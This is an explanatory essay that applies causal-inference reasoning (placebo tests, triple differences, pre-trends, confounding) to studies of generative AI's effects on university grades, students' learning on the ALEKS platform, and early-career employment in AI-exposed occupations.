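Passing a placebo test is reassuring only if the rival causes could affect the placebo group as much as the main group, and if the estimate is precise. A placebo estimate of zero, give or take 20 points, does not rule out a bias of 10 points.

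### Why a distinctive prediction is worth more than another control

A control variable accounts for one rival explanation, and only if somebody has thought of it and measured it. If researchers find a pattern that AI would produce but the rival causes would not, that can be evidence against many of them at once, including some that nobody has recorded.

Suppose exam results fall, and an analyst controls for students' earlier marks in mathematics. That helps rule out weak preparation as the cause, but not a shortage of teaching assistants or a loss of motivation. Now suppose marks fall on questions answered in an exam room but rise on the same kind of question answered at home. Any of these three causes could explain the fall, but none of them would explain the rise.

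The predicted pattern is stronger evidence of an effect of AI if it would be unlikely without one. If the pattern had an 80% chance of appearing with an effect and a 10% chance without one, seeing it multiplies the odds that AI had an effect by 8. A general rise in grades that is equally likely either way does not change the odds.

### A grades at a Texas university

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, tested a prediction of this kind at a large public university in Texas. State law requires universities to post their syllabi online, so Chirikov could measure each course's exposure to AI from syllabi published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. A language model listed the tasks in each syllabus, and a course's exposure was the share of those tasks that involved writing or coding. The study follows 319 courses every fall from 2018 to 2025,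 with about 507,000 enrolments.

After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with neither, but few courses are at either extreme. Writing and coding made up 24% of tasks on average, which implies a rise of about 3 points in the average course if AI had no effect on courses without such tasks. The actual share of As rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

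The extra As came mostly from students who would otherwise have got an A− or a B+, and the share of Ds and Fs barely changed. The finding is essentially about writing, because coding made up only about 1% of tasks and the estimate for coding alone is 3 points with a standard error of 13.

Grades could have risen because students learned more. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which access to AI raised undergraduates' scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Alternatively, stronger students might have moved into writing courses. Chirikov argues that in either case grades should have risen whether instructors relied on homework or on exams. If students were handing in a chatbot's work, grades should have risen mainly where homework counted for more.

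The triple difference supports the chatbot explanation. In courses where take-home work made up no more than 30% of the grade, the effect of exposure was close to zero, at 1.7 points. Where it made up more than 30%, the effect was 16.1 points larger, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 29. If results in courses in the same department tend to rise and fall together, the interval is wider and only just excludes zero.

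This makes better learning and sorting less likely as the main explanation, but doesn't exclude them. The interval for the exam-based courses runs from −7 to +11 points, so AI could have improved learning somewhat. Practice with long essays may also improve later essays without helping in a timed exam. Stronger students could also have moved specifically into writing courses with a lot of homework. Chirikov found no significant change in enrolments, but head counts don't show which students enrolled.

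The 16.1 points may also not be the effect of homework itself, because courses with more homework may differ in other ways, such as attracting students who are keener to use chatbots. Caron re-analysed Gruber's data with this problem in mind and found weaker evidence that the laws affected workers differently because of how likely they were to use the cover.

### The earlier Israeli study and the return to classrooms

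Chirikov's design responds to an earlier one in *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), first released in 2025. They compared courses at an Israeli university where presentations and work done at home made up at least 40% of the grade with courses where they made up at most 10%. They also compared each student's grades across the two kinds of course, so that differences in ability between students would largely cancel. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the courses with more presentations and work done at home rose by about 1 point out of 100 in the first year and 1.5 in the second, relative to the exam-based courses.

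Chirikov objects that such different courses may have changed for reasons other than AI, particularly because in-person teaching resumed after the pandemic at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The data partly support this objection. The home-based courses averaged 36 students and a grade of 90, compared with 78 students and a grade of 84 in the exam-based ones. When Hausman and colleagues matched similar courses, the estimates fell to between 0.5 and 0.8 points, and those for the second year were no longer statistically significant.

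The Texas study also compares homework with exams, but it subtracts the change in courses with little writing or coding. If the return to classrooms affected all homework-based grading equally, its effect cancels out. If grading in writing courses became more generous in 2020 and stayed that way, the effect cancels out only partly, because the baseline runs from 2018 to 2022 and includes two years before the change. The main estimate is still 13 points without fall 2020 and 11 points with data only from 2021 onwards, where the more generous grading would cancel out fully. Chirikov doesn't report either check for the triple difference.

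None of these checks would rule out a change in grading after 2022 that was confined to writing courses with a lot of homework. For example, markers of exams and lab reports might have returned to stricter standards while markers of essays kept their pandemic habits. Writing is most common in the humanities and social sciences, and none of Chirikov's published checks compares courses within the same field. Just adding the field as a control would not help, because Liu shows that controlling for a fixed characteristic in this way does not change the triple difference when every course appears in every year. Liu's remedy is to match courses with similar characteristics before comparing them.

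Chirikov also ran a placebo test with the share of oral presentations in each course, reasoning that AI is weaker at those. The estimated effect on A grades was 6 points and not statistically significant. But its standard error was 9, so the confidence interval runs from −12 to +24 and includes the main estimate of 13. The test could easily have missed a bias as large as the effect it was meant to check. The true effect may not be zero either, since students can have a chatbot write the slides and the script, and Hausman and colleagues count presentations among the work that AI can help with.

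### Word problems and graph problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* makes finer comparisons, because the ALEKS platform records how long students spend on each problem. Students could not simply paste a graph problem into a chatbot as they could a word problem, because it requires reading a plot and manipulating it on the screen. The study covers 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 and models the average time spent on each topic in each quarter of a year:

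log of time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT)

The quarter effect removes anything that made students faster or slower on both kinds of problem. For college students β is −0.0284, so after 11 quarters the time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, is exp(−0.0284 × 11) = 0.73 of what it was. The estimates by age are:

| Students | Change after 11 quarters | 95% confidence interval |
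|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

These figures describe the end of the period. A model with a single drop at ChatGPT's release gives estimates closer to an average over the period, at 10% for college and 14% for high school. Older students may do more of their work alone and have easier access to chatbots, which could explain the age pattern, but other distractions also increase with age.

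The next comparison comes from an ALEKS placement test that over 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Only some students take it under supervision. Across 12.2 million response times, the relative time on word problems fell by 11.6% for unsupervised students and did not change for supervised students (confidence interval −3.0% to +3.1%). This interval is narrow enough that the placebo test, unlike the one with oral presentations, could have detected an effect as large as the main one. Better teaching or a clearer layout for word problems should have made students faster in both settings.

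Supervision also blocks friends, notes and websites with worked answers, so this comparison alone can't show that chatbots caused the gap. But the gap opened only after ChatGPT's release, which makes chatbots a more likely cause.

To see whether students were retaining less, the researchers used a second sitting of the placement test, which students take after a chance to practise. ALEKS normally picks questions to suit each student, which would distort success rates, so the researchers used only the one question in 30 that it assigns independently of the student's earlier answers. In 6,698 supervised answers, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems over 11 quarters (confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.56 to 0.98). In 3,223 unsupervised answers, the same odds rose by 85%.

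The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students would otherwise have got 60% of word problems right, the supervised estimate implies that they got 53% right, and the unsupervised estimate implies 74%.

### How much the reversal proves

Weaker incoming students, harder word problems or a change in the curriculum would push supervised and unsupervised results in the same direction. Impatient students would spend less time on word problems but also get fewer right. Students working unsupervised became both faster and more accurate, as they would if they were copying from a chatbot.

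The evidence that the two estimates differ is also stronger than the evidence that either one differs from zero. In log odds per quarter, the unsupervised estimate is +0.056 and the supervised one is −0.026. The difference between them is a triple difference, across time, type of problem and supervision. If the two samples are independent, this difference is about three times its standard error, while each estimate is only a little over twice its own.

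But the difference mainly shows that students were getting help during unsupervised tests. Whether chatbots reduced learning depends on the supervised estimate, which is less certain. The paper argues that only a cause that works differently under supervision could produce both results. But chatbots could have raised the unsupervised marks while a separate decline in reading, like the one PISA found, made word problems harder for students working alone. Supervised times did not change, which is some evidence against this, because weaker readers would probably have taken longer over word problems. It isn't conclusive, though, because they might also have given up sooner.

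Other studies make it more plausible that AI harms learning. Strömberg and colleagues used a different design and found the same reversal between homework and exams. In the randomised Turkish trial, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but scored lower on the exam, which they took without it.

Other results are less supportive. Contractor and Reyes's experiment found a gain in unaided scores. Hausman and colleagues compared second-year students who had taken AI-compatible introductory courses before ChatGPT's release with those who had taken them afterward. In later courses where AI could help, the students with AI experience scored 0.9 points higher. In later courses where it couldn't, they scored 0.5 points lower, but the standard error was 0.35, so the result is compatible with no harm.

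### Objections to the ALEKS study

The retention result comes from a small sample of 6,698 answers, which average fewer than five per question per quarter across 66 questions and 22 quarters. The researchers tested the result by shuffling the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the questions 1,000 times. When they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty, 2.7% of the shuffles gave an estimate at least as large as the real one. When they shuffled among all the questions, 5.6% did, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The main text reports only the 2.7% figure.

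There is also little history to check it against. The retention data start in the third quarter of 2020, so they cover little more than two years before ChatGPT, and the pandemic affected all of that period. The appendix lists placebo tests with imaginary release dates in 2018 and 2019, but these amount to the same test, because a trend that starts before the data do is a straight line through all of the earlier quarters.

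The data on learning times go back further and show a pre-trend. Before ChatGPT, college students were getting slower on word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. If that trend had continued, it would have hidden part of the later fall, so the paper treats its unadjusted estimate of 26.9% as conservative. Adjusting for the trend raises the estimate to 35.8%. But the earlier movements look partly cyclical, so the trend might have reversed on its own. To explain the whole fall, it would have had to reverse and run at four times its earlier speed.

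One significance check on learning times failed. A wild cluster bootstrap, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a result, gave a p-value of about 1. The paper attributes this to the quarter effects absorbing nearly all the variation the method needs, which is hard to accept because a quarter effect is the same for both kinds of problem and cannot absorb a difference between them. Three other methods gave p-values below 0.001, so a fault in how the bootstrap ran seems more likely, but the discrepancy needs to be resolved.

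The study times and the retention results also come from different students, so the data cannot show that the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company could benefit from a finding that colleges need supervised tests and problems that resist AI. But the study also implies that ALEKS may credit students with knowledge they don't have, which could hurt the product's reputation. The researchers offer anonymised data on request, so others can check the results.

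The comparison with graph problems will also become less useful. Newer models can read images and operate a browser, so students can increasingly hand over graph problems too. If AI cut the time spent on word problems by 30% and on graph problems by 20%, the measured fall would be only 12.5%, because 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If it cut both by 30%, the comparison would show no effect, even though students were doing much less of the work themselves. Times on graph problems were stable up to 2025, so this has probably not distorted the published figures much. In later data, a shrinking gap could mean either that students had stopped using chatbots or that they were using them for both kinds of problem. Supervised tests could still distinguish the two, because students take them without chatbots.

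## Early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations: the payroll evidence

Occupations differ in how much of their work AI can do, just as Chirikov's courses did, so researchers can use a similar triple difference for jobs. They compare exposed with less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT, among young and experienced workers. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three Stanford University economists, who revised it in August 2026. They report that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the economy.

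The headline figure was 13% in the first version, from August 2025, and 16% in the November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), also called *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Both figures came from a different measure, which compared jobs within the same firm, so the gap did not grow from 13% to 19% in a year. On the new measure, it was already 15% in July 2025.

### The payroll records

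ADP runs the payroll for American companies that together employ over 26 million people. The study uses records for 3.5 to 5 million of their full-time workers each month, all at firms with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Keeping the same firms throughout prevents changes in ADP's client list from looking like changes in employment. Otherwise, if a large bank became a client in 2024, the number of young bank tellers in the data would jump even if nobody had hired any.

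A drawback is that the sample includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% after November 2022, compared with 3.1% for all American payroll jobs outside farming. When the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, total employment in the data fell by 3.7%, but the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers looked similar.

About 30% of workers have no recorded job title. The researchers filled in a missing occupation from the same worker's earlier records or, failing that, later ones. This affects the size of the result more than they suggest. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers fell by 12% when both earlier and later records were used, but by only 7% with earlier records alone and 8% with no filling. One possible reason is that an occupation missing in 2022 can be filled in from a 2024 record,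 while one missing in June 2026 has no later record to draw on. Using later records would then add more workers to the start of the period than to the end. That would exaggerate the gap between exposed and other occupations only if it affected the exposed ones more.

### How an occupation gets its exposure score

The main exposure scores come from a 2024 article in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They rated the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. A task is directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would need extra software built around the model. The score that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, called β, relies on ratings by GPT-4 and counts indirect exposure at half weight:

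β = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share of tasks indirectly exposed

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of them directly exposed and four indirectly, scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The researchers then sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Software developers, accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and plumbers, cleaners and warehouse labourers are in the least exposed. Each occupation counts equally in the sorting, however many people work in it, so the fifths differ in size. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth held 38.3% of the workers and the least exposed held 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month.

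A high score means that AI could save time, not necessarily that it could replace the worker. Chief executives are also in the most exposed fifth, and in the ADP data they are its largest occupation, ahead of customer service representatives, who far outnumber them nationally. ADP has therefore probably converted some job titles to the wrong occupation codes. Such errors tend to blur differences between occupations, and if they are more common among senior staff, they could hide a small effect on older workers.

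The study also uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. The index records what people use AI for, but it measures exposure rather than adoption, because it doesn't show whether a given employer uses Claude and it counts a student's request for code towards programming occupations. Five other exposure measures gave similar results, with employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations falling by 10 to 13%.

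### Where the 19% comes from

The headline figure needs no regression. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the numbers changed as follows:

| Occupations | November 2022 | Change | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | −11% | 50.7 |
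| Three least exposed fifths | 43 | +10% | 47.3 |
| All | 100 | −2% | 98.0 |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had 62.7 young workers. They had 50.7, which is 19% fewer (50.7/62.7 = 0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This calculation is a difference-in-differences in ratio form that uses the growth of the less exposed occupations as the counterfactual.

More than half of the 19% therefore comes from the fall in exposed occupations and the rest from growth in less exposed ones. This split matters if there were spillovers. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a warehouse, which lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in less exposed ones. In the extreme case, all 4.3 of the extra workers in less exposed occupations would have had exposed jobs without AI. The exposed occupations would then have had 55 young workers instead of 50.7,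 and the effect of AI would be −8% instead of −19%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups. But that check covers people who already had a job in the data, so it would not include graduates who settle for a different first job.

### Older workers as the comparison

The researchers also ran a regression across occupations, weighted by employment, to compare employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths separately for each age group. For workers aged 22 to 25, the estimate is −0.179, meaning that employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. The estimate is −0.048 for those aged 26 to 30 and 0.001 for those aged 35 to 40. Subtracting the estimate for 35- to 40-year-olds from the one for the youngest group gives a triple difference of −0.18.

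This makes some rival causes less likely. If customers had bought less of what exposed occupations produce, employers should have needed fewer workers of every age. Older workers serve as an imperfect placebo group because AI could affect them too. If it made experienced programmers more valuable, for example, the triple difference would include that gain.

A bigger problem is that young workers' employment depends more on new hiring. Someone who was 23 in November 2022 was at least 26 by June 2026, so nearly everyone in the original age group had left it. The group's size in 2026 therefore depends on how many people employers had hired since 2022, whereas most 45-year-olds already had jobs. A hiring freeze that applied equally to all ages would reduce the number of young workers first. It could also affect exposed occupations more, because more of them require a degree and so recruit people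 at 22 or later.

The hiring records partly support this account. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed at all ages and levels of exposure. The gap among young workers opened because hiring fell further in exposed occupations. Layoffs do not explain it, since young workers' departures slowed at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a general slowdown is not enough to explain this, because employers cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than the group's normal turnover would imply. They found a similar gap in occupations that rarely require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where dependence on hiring differs less between exposed and unexposed work. These checks make a purely mechanical explanation unlikely, but they don't show why employers hired fewer young people.

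Salary data add little to the employment evidence. Real starting salaries for young workers show no clear relationship with exposure to AI, although a fall in demand for these workers would normally lower their pay. Employers may be slow to change salaries, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

### Automating and complementary uses

If AI is replacing young workers, their employment should fall most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to it. The Anthropic index can be used to test this because it separates automating uses from complementary ones. In automating uses, the person delegates a task, such as formatting a document, or passes error messages back until the code works. In complementary uses, the person learns something, checks their own work or develops a draft with the chatbot.

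Brynjolfsson and colleagues put both measures into one regression, along with overall Claude use for each occupation's tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automating use. The difference was 3.6 points for those aged 26 to 30 and 0.8 points for those aged 41 to 49. Complementary use had no clear relationship with employment among young workers, but was associated with growth 2.4 points higher among those aged 41 to 49. Later releases of the index gave similar results, with automating use associated with growth 8.4 points lower among the youngest workers.

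This is the study's most distinctive evidence, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously hurt young workers more in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. But the occupations with the most automating use include receptionists, accountants and office supervisors, whose routine work employers could also move abroad or hand to older software. The regression doesn't control for this, or for education. Some occupations with little complementary use also have hardly any recorded Claude use, so part of the contrast is between jobs where people use Claude and jobs where they don't. The researchers found similar patterns after dropping the occupations with the least use.

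### Adding controls

The next check asks whether the estimate of −0.179 survives when the regression compares occupations that are alike in other ways. The estimates below are all for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed:

| Control | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | 0.036 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Interest-rate exposure | −0.178 | 0.041 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
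| Remote work | −0.152 | 0.046 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | 0.053 | −0.20 to +0.01 |
| All three | −0.080 | 0.057 | −0.19 to +0.03 |

Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Controlling for how strongly each occupation's employment responded to interest rates before 2020 barely changes the results. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the researchers acknowledge that the measure mainly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

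Remote work accounts for about 3 of the 18 points. This conflicts with a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, in which most of the apparent AI effect disappears once remote work is included. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on ADP data, the apparent effect remained. After accounting for remote work, one standard deviation more AI exposure went with a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025. But the regression fails a placebo test, because it also gives an "effect" more than a third as large (−0.6 points) for 2018, when there was no generative AI to cause it.

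The result does not depend on the technology industry. In the larger panel of firms that starts in 2021, the estimate is −0.193. It becomes −0.190 without computer occupations and −0.166 without technology firms.

### Education: confounder or mediator?

Only controlling for education changes the estimate much. When the regression compares occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimate roughly halves, from −0.179 to −0.091, and is no longer significant at the 5% level. In the panel that starts in 2021, it shrinks from −0.193 to −0.059. Whether this weakens the case for an effect of AI depends on why occupations with many graduates lost young workers.

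If the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers found recent graduates less well prepared, occupations that recruit graduates would have hired fewer young people even without AI. These occupations also tend to be AI-exposed, so education would be a confounder. In that case, the estimate without the control would wrongly include the effect of disrupted schooling in the effect of AI, and the estimate with the control, −0.091, would be closer to the truth.

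If AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks and courses, it would reduce demand for young graduates in particular, because they have plenty of that knowledge and little experience. The falling value of what they learned would then be a mediator, like homework time in the Chinese study. Controlling for education would therefore remove part of AI's effect, and −0.179 would be the better estimate.

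The control is the share of graduates in each occupation in 2017, which AI could not have changed, so it cannot be a mediator. But it can act like one because, like the exposure score, it partly measures how much an occupation relies on knowledge from books. When the researchers scored occupations directly for such knowledge, employment of young workers grew more slowly in those that relied on it more. That relationship also became insignificant once they controlled for education.

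Both accounts predict the same numbers, so adjusting further for the share of graduates cannot show which is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range, with a shortfall of about 9 to 18 points. The range reasonably describes the choice, but AI's true effect could lie outside it, because each estimate has a margin of error and another confounder could bias the estimates.

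The regression also has few comparable occupations. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there is no unexposed counterpart for lawyers or software developers. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers aged up to 30. Poor preparation among graduates cannot easily explain this gap. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made little difference. Something other than differences in AI exposure seems to have affected young people in these jobs, unless the exposure scores are poor at ranking occupations that are nearly all exposed to some extent.

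### Comparing jobs within the same firm

The measure behind the earlier headlines compares young workers in different occupations at the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts its whole workforce because of interest rates, the cut affects AI-exposed and less exposed jobs alike, so the comparison removes it.

In the first version of the study, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 11.7 log points relative to the least exposed fifth, or about 11%. The second version's headline figure of 16% seems to be a conversion error. Its estimate was 15 log points, which is a fall of 14% (1 − exp(−0.15)), but exp(0.15) − 1 gives 16%. For the 2026 revision, the researchers improved the matching of occupation codes and filled in missing ones. The estimated fall for the most exposed fifth is now about 5% under the first version's rules for choosing firms, and could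 be due to chance (p = 0.26). Under looser rules that admit more small firms, it is about 7% (p = 0.03). The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up better, at 11 to 12%.

The same revision therefore shrank the firm-adjusted estimate for the most exposed fifth and changed the headline to a larger, simpler figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose the change and explain that the simple figure requires no modelling choices. That is true of the arithmetic, but the figure adjusts only for growth in less exposed occupations.

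In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the same researchers reported that the decline within firms became significant only in 2024. They concluded that earlier declines were probably due at least partly to causes other than AI. The 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes those earlier declines.

### The trend before ChatGPT

The November 2025 version said that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models became common. The 2026 revision qualifies this claim with a second panel of firms, which starts in January 2018 and shows a large swing during the pandemic.

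Relative to the least exposed fifth, young employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when offices could move online and restaurants could not. It then fell by about 30 points up to June 2026. The first 13 points of that fall cancelled the pandemic rise, and the other 17 took the gap below its old level:

13 − 30 = −17

The crossing point came at about the time of ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have stopped there. Instead the decline continued for more than three years, even after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall. In the latest data, ADP Research, which runs the dashboard with the Stanford lab, reports that employment of young workers fell by 4.3% in highly exposed occupations in the year to June 2026 and was flat in the least exposed.

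The decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared, which weakens the case that AI caused it. Employment fell by 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 5.4 points a year. It fell by another 17 points over the next three and a half years and a little more, or just under 5 points a year. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line, as in the second version of the Rambachan–Roth method, predicts a further fall of about 19 points. Since that is more than the 17 points observed, none of the later decline would be left to attribute to AI.

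A straight line may be the wrong counterfactual, because the earlier fall had an obvious cause, the unwinding of the pandemic boom, which should have run its course. For the fall to continue at about the same pace, a new cause would have had to take over. AI could be that cause, but the researchers also name disrupted education and remote work as plausible contributors. Their argument also assumes that the gap would have settled at its 2018–19 level, but the panel includes only two years from before the pandemic, too few to show whether that level was stable.

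### Does the gap exist outside the ADP sample?

The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, also records age and occupation. In its data, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less between 2022 and 2024 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the ADP data, the gap over the same years is 13.2 points. The survey's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less growth to 1.1 points more, so sampling error in the survey cannot explain the difference between the two estimates.

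The fact that ADP's sample contains only full-time employees also cannot explain the difference between the two estimates. Restricting the survey to similar workers changes its estimate only to −1.9 points. Part of the difference may come from a revision of the survey's weights in 2024, when the Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration. Counting respondents without weights gives −4.7 points, which is still much smaller than the ADP figure.

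Professional services, information and finance, where the gap is widest, also account for a larger share of young workers in the ADP sample (34%) than in the survey (22%). Reweighting ADP's gaps in five broad sectors to the national mix changes their average from about −12.6 points to about −10.9. The mix of sectors therefore explains less than 2 points of the 11-point difference between the two sources.

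Most of the disagreement lies within sectors, and one in particular:

| Sector | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The survey and ADP's records match closely in professional services, information and finance, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to ADP's data, although the survey's interval there is wide, from −35 to −7 points. In education, health and public administration, young people in exposed occupations did better than others nationally but not at ADP's clients. Young workers may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which would produce a loss at ADP's clients but not nationally. The 19% figure therefore describes these firms and may not hold for all young Americans.

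Other national data are mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment is 5 points lower for graduates of the most exposed degrees. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports no significant rise in unemployment in a household survey.

ADP anonymises its clients, so the researchers could not check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that hired fewer young people. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. The decline for exposed young workers was largest in states with the heaviest use, at about 19% in the most exposed fifth, and smallest in those with the lightest. States with heavy use may differ in other ways, such as how much their employers expanded during the pandemic.

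Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. They call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" in the paper, and Chandar labels them "Correlations, not causal" in slides for a July 2026 talk, *AI and Labor Market Trends*. In a summary published with the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists write that the data alone cannot establish how much of the gap generative AI caused.

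## Rival explanations of the fall in early-career jobs

The 19% shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found is a gap between more and less AI-exposed occupations, so any cause that hurt young people more in exposed occupations than in others could have produced it. Researchers have mostly looked at rising interest rates, an ordinary hiring slump and remote work. Others argue that, whatever the cause, the decline began too early for AI to have started it. Researchers can test each of these claims because each implies something about when or where early-career jobs should have declined.

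### Rising interest rates

If the US Federal Reserve caused the decline by raising interest rates from March 2022, hiring in AI-exposed occupations should have started falling that spring, and those occupations should be unusually sensitive to interest rates.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. They doubt that firms could have replaced staff with AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline in jobs for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with data protection for businesses.

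Iscenko and Curto Millet's evidence on sensitivity to borrowing costs is indirect. About 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance or professional services, which they regard as the most sensitive sectors, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. But Tucker (2026) measured sensitivity more directly in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, and found that industries with high AI exposure did not react more than others to unexpected changes in monetary policy.

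Tucker used employers' administrative records, grouped by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 points of the 12% fall, which would leave at least 9 points for other causes.

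Tucker also found that when ChatGPT came out, hiring of young workers dropped abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. A gradual rise in interest rates would not obviously cause a sudden drop. But if Iscenko and Curto Millet are right about how slowly firms adopt software, the drop came too soon for AI to have replaced anyone. Employers may have reacted to what they expected AI to do, or the drop may have come from the wave of technology layoffs that began in late 2022, around the time of the release. Some of Tucker's estimates also show trends shifting earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

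In Sweden, the central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used those seven months to separate the two causes in 4.6 million job advertisements:

log of advertisements = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ × (exposed, from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed, from December 2022)

Advertisements in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 12% relative to other occupations after the rate rise (β₁ = −0.127), and by another 6% after ChatGPT's release (β₂ = −0.062). The second fall could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but it could also have been as large as the first, because the 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from about −0.14 to +0.01. With the exposure scores that the Stanford economists use, a larger share of the fall comes after ChatGPT's release.

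Employment data show a different pattern from job advertisements. Using registers of all Swedish employees, Lodefalk and colleagues compared occupations within the same employer, which removes any effect of interest rates on the employer as a whole. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 5.5% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the others, while employment of workers over 50 had risen by 1.3%. Most of the gap opened in 2024 and 2025, long after the first rate rise. The groups were not on parallel trends before ChatGPT, but the earlier trend for young workers was in the opposite direction, so assuming it would have continued makes the estimated loss larger.

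Evidence from Norway is a problem for both explanations. The central bank raised rates from zero in September 2021 to 4.5% by January 2024, and Norwegians are among the world's heaviest users of AI, so either cause should have opened an employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, followed private-sector employment up to February 2026. Employment weakened for young software developers, but the estimated gap across all occupations is close to zero, with a wide margin of error. A Finnish study that they summarise, which used the same design as the Stanford study, found no effect.

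### A hiring slump that hits entrants first

A hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group first. Iscenko and Curto Millet illustrate this with an imagined occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The 22-to-25 group loses a quarter of its members, because a quarter of them turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size, because as many people age into them as out of them.

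A moderate slump in hiring can cause a large fall in early-career jobs if it lasts. In the same occupation, a 19% cut in entry-level hiring would shrink the youngest group by about 5% in the first year and by 19% after four years, when everyone in the group would have been hired at the lower rate. Employers could therefore have produced a gap like the one in the payroll data by cutting entry-level hiring by about a fifth more in exposed occupations than elsewhere and keeping it there, but this calculation doesn't explain why they would have done so.

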